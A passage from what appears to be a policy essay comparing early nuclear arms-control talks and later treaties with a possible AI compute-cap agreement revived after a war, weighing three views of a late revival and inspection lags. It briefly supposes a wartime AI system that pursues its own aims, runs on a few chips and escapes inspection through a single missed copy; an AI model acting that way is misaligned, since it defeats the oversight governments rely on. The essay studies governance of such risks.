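The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded five days later by proposing the opposite order. Governments would first ban atomic bombs and destroy all existing ones within three months, then work out controls, and the veto would remain. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and give up its own project while the Americans still had bombs, whereas Gromyko's would have required the Americans to disarm before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building one. The United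 States had about nine bombs at the time, and in July it tested two more at Bikini Atoll while the talks continued.

On 30 December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not take effect without Soviet agreement, and the talks dragged on without result. On 29 August 1949, when the United States had about 170 bombs, the Soviet Union tested its first, a close copy of an American design that its spies had obtained.

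Baruch presented his plan ten months after Hiroshima, and the Soviet test came 38 months later. The negotiators were not obviously short of time. They lacked trust, and the war had left one side with a weapon that the other wanted. Historians still dispute whether Stalin would have accepted any plan, since he had ordered a full-scale effort to build a bomb in August 1945. An existing AI agreement would at least already specify who must do what first, but a side that came out of the war well ahead would probably want to renegotiate that order.

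Nuclear controls that came much later still proved useful. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed in 1963 to stop testing in the atmosphere, which greatly reduced radioactive fallout. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, and the two superpowers began to limit their missiles in 1972. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but nine have them today. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. These outcomes are also partly due to alliances, costs and the end of the Cold War.

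Controls on nuclear weapons worked even though they came late, because a bomb does nothing until someone uses it. Each additional country or warhead also adds to the danger, so a limit is worth having even after the first thousand warheads have been built. Countries also need large plants to make the fissile material. A wartime AI system that pursued its own aims and could run on a few chips might have none of these properties.

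### Three views of a late revival

Revival would come too late if the war and the lag used up the critical period. For that to happen, either the war would have to be long or forecasts like those for 2027 would have to be right, and fighting could not slow AI much. Revival could also come too late without any loss of human control. Scher and colleagues warn that some developments would rule out reliable verification, including faster feedback between AI and AI research, chipmaking by more suppliers, and the wider spread of hardware. A war would encourage all of these. Scher and colleagues also estimate that the country closest behind the United States and China would need perhaps a couple of years to catch up, so after 38 months, a cap between the two belligerents might restore control over only some of the dangerous developers.

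On a more hopeful view, the revived agreement could contain what the war produced, as the nuclear treaties did. The original cap would have failed, but the inspectors and records could still be used to enforce the protocol's limits on wartime models and stop transfers to other countries. For this to work, the models must still obey their operators and need enough chips for inspectors to find them, and the danger must still grow with more copies or stronger successors. Both governments must also prefer a known rival system to an unknown one. The case is fairly strong if the war produces a powerful military planning model that needs thousands of chips, but weak if it produces a misaligned system that can run in an office, because a single missed copy could defeat the effort.

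The remaining view is that dormancy is worth planning mainly for short wars and ceasefires. Half the wars in the Correlates of War data ended within 139 days, which gives this view some support. In the short case, the cap returns in time if the critical period lasts only seven more months, or 13 if the war doubles the pace of AI progress. Few of the models from the outbreak would be badly out of date, and most inspectors would still remember the sites.

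But very long lags can follow short conflicts, such as the almost four years before inspectors returned to Iraq and the 17 months or more at Iran's bombed sites. With a lag like Iraq's, a compute cap would lose more time to a week of fighting than it would in the long case.

Preparation would not have removed most of those delays, because the governments did not want to resume. Iraq and Iran also could not inspect the countries that had bombed them, so readmitting inspectors would not have gained them similar access in return. Under a mutual cap, each power that let inspectors in would get its own inspectors back into the other's data centres. A lag of one month is plausible only if, at the ceasefire, both governments want that access more than they want to finish the training runs they began during the war.
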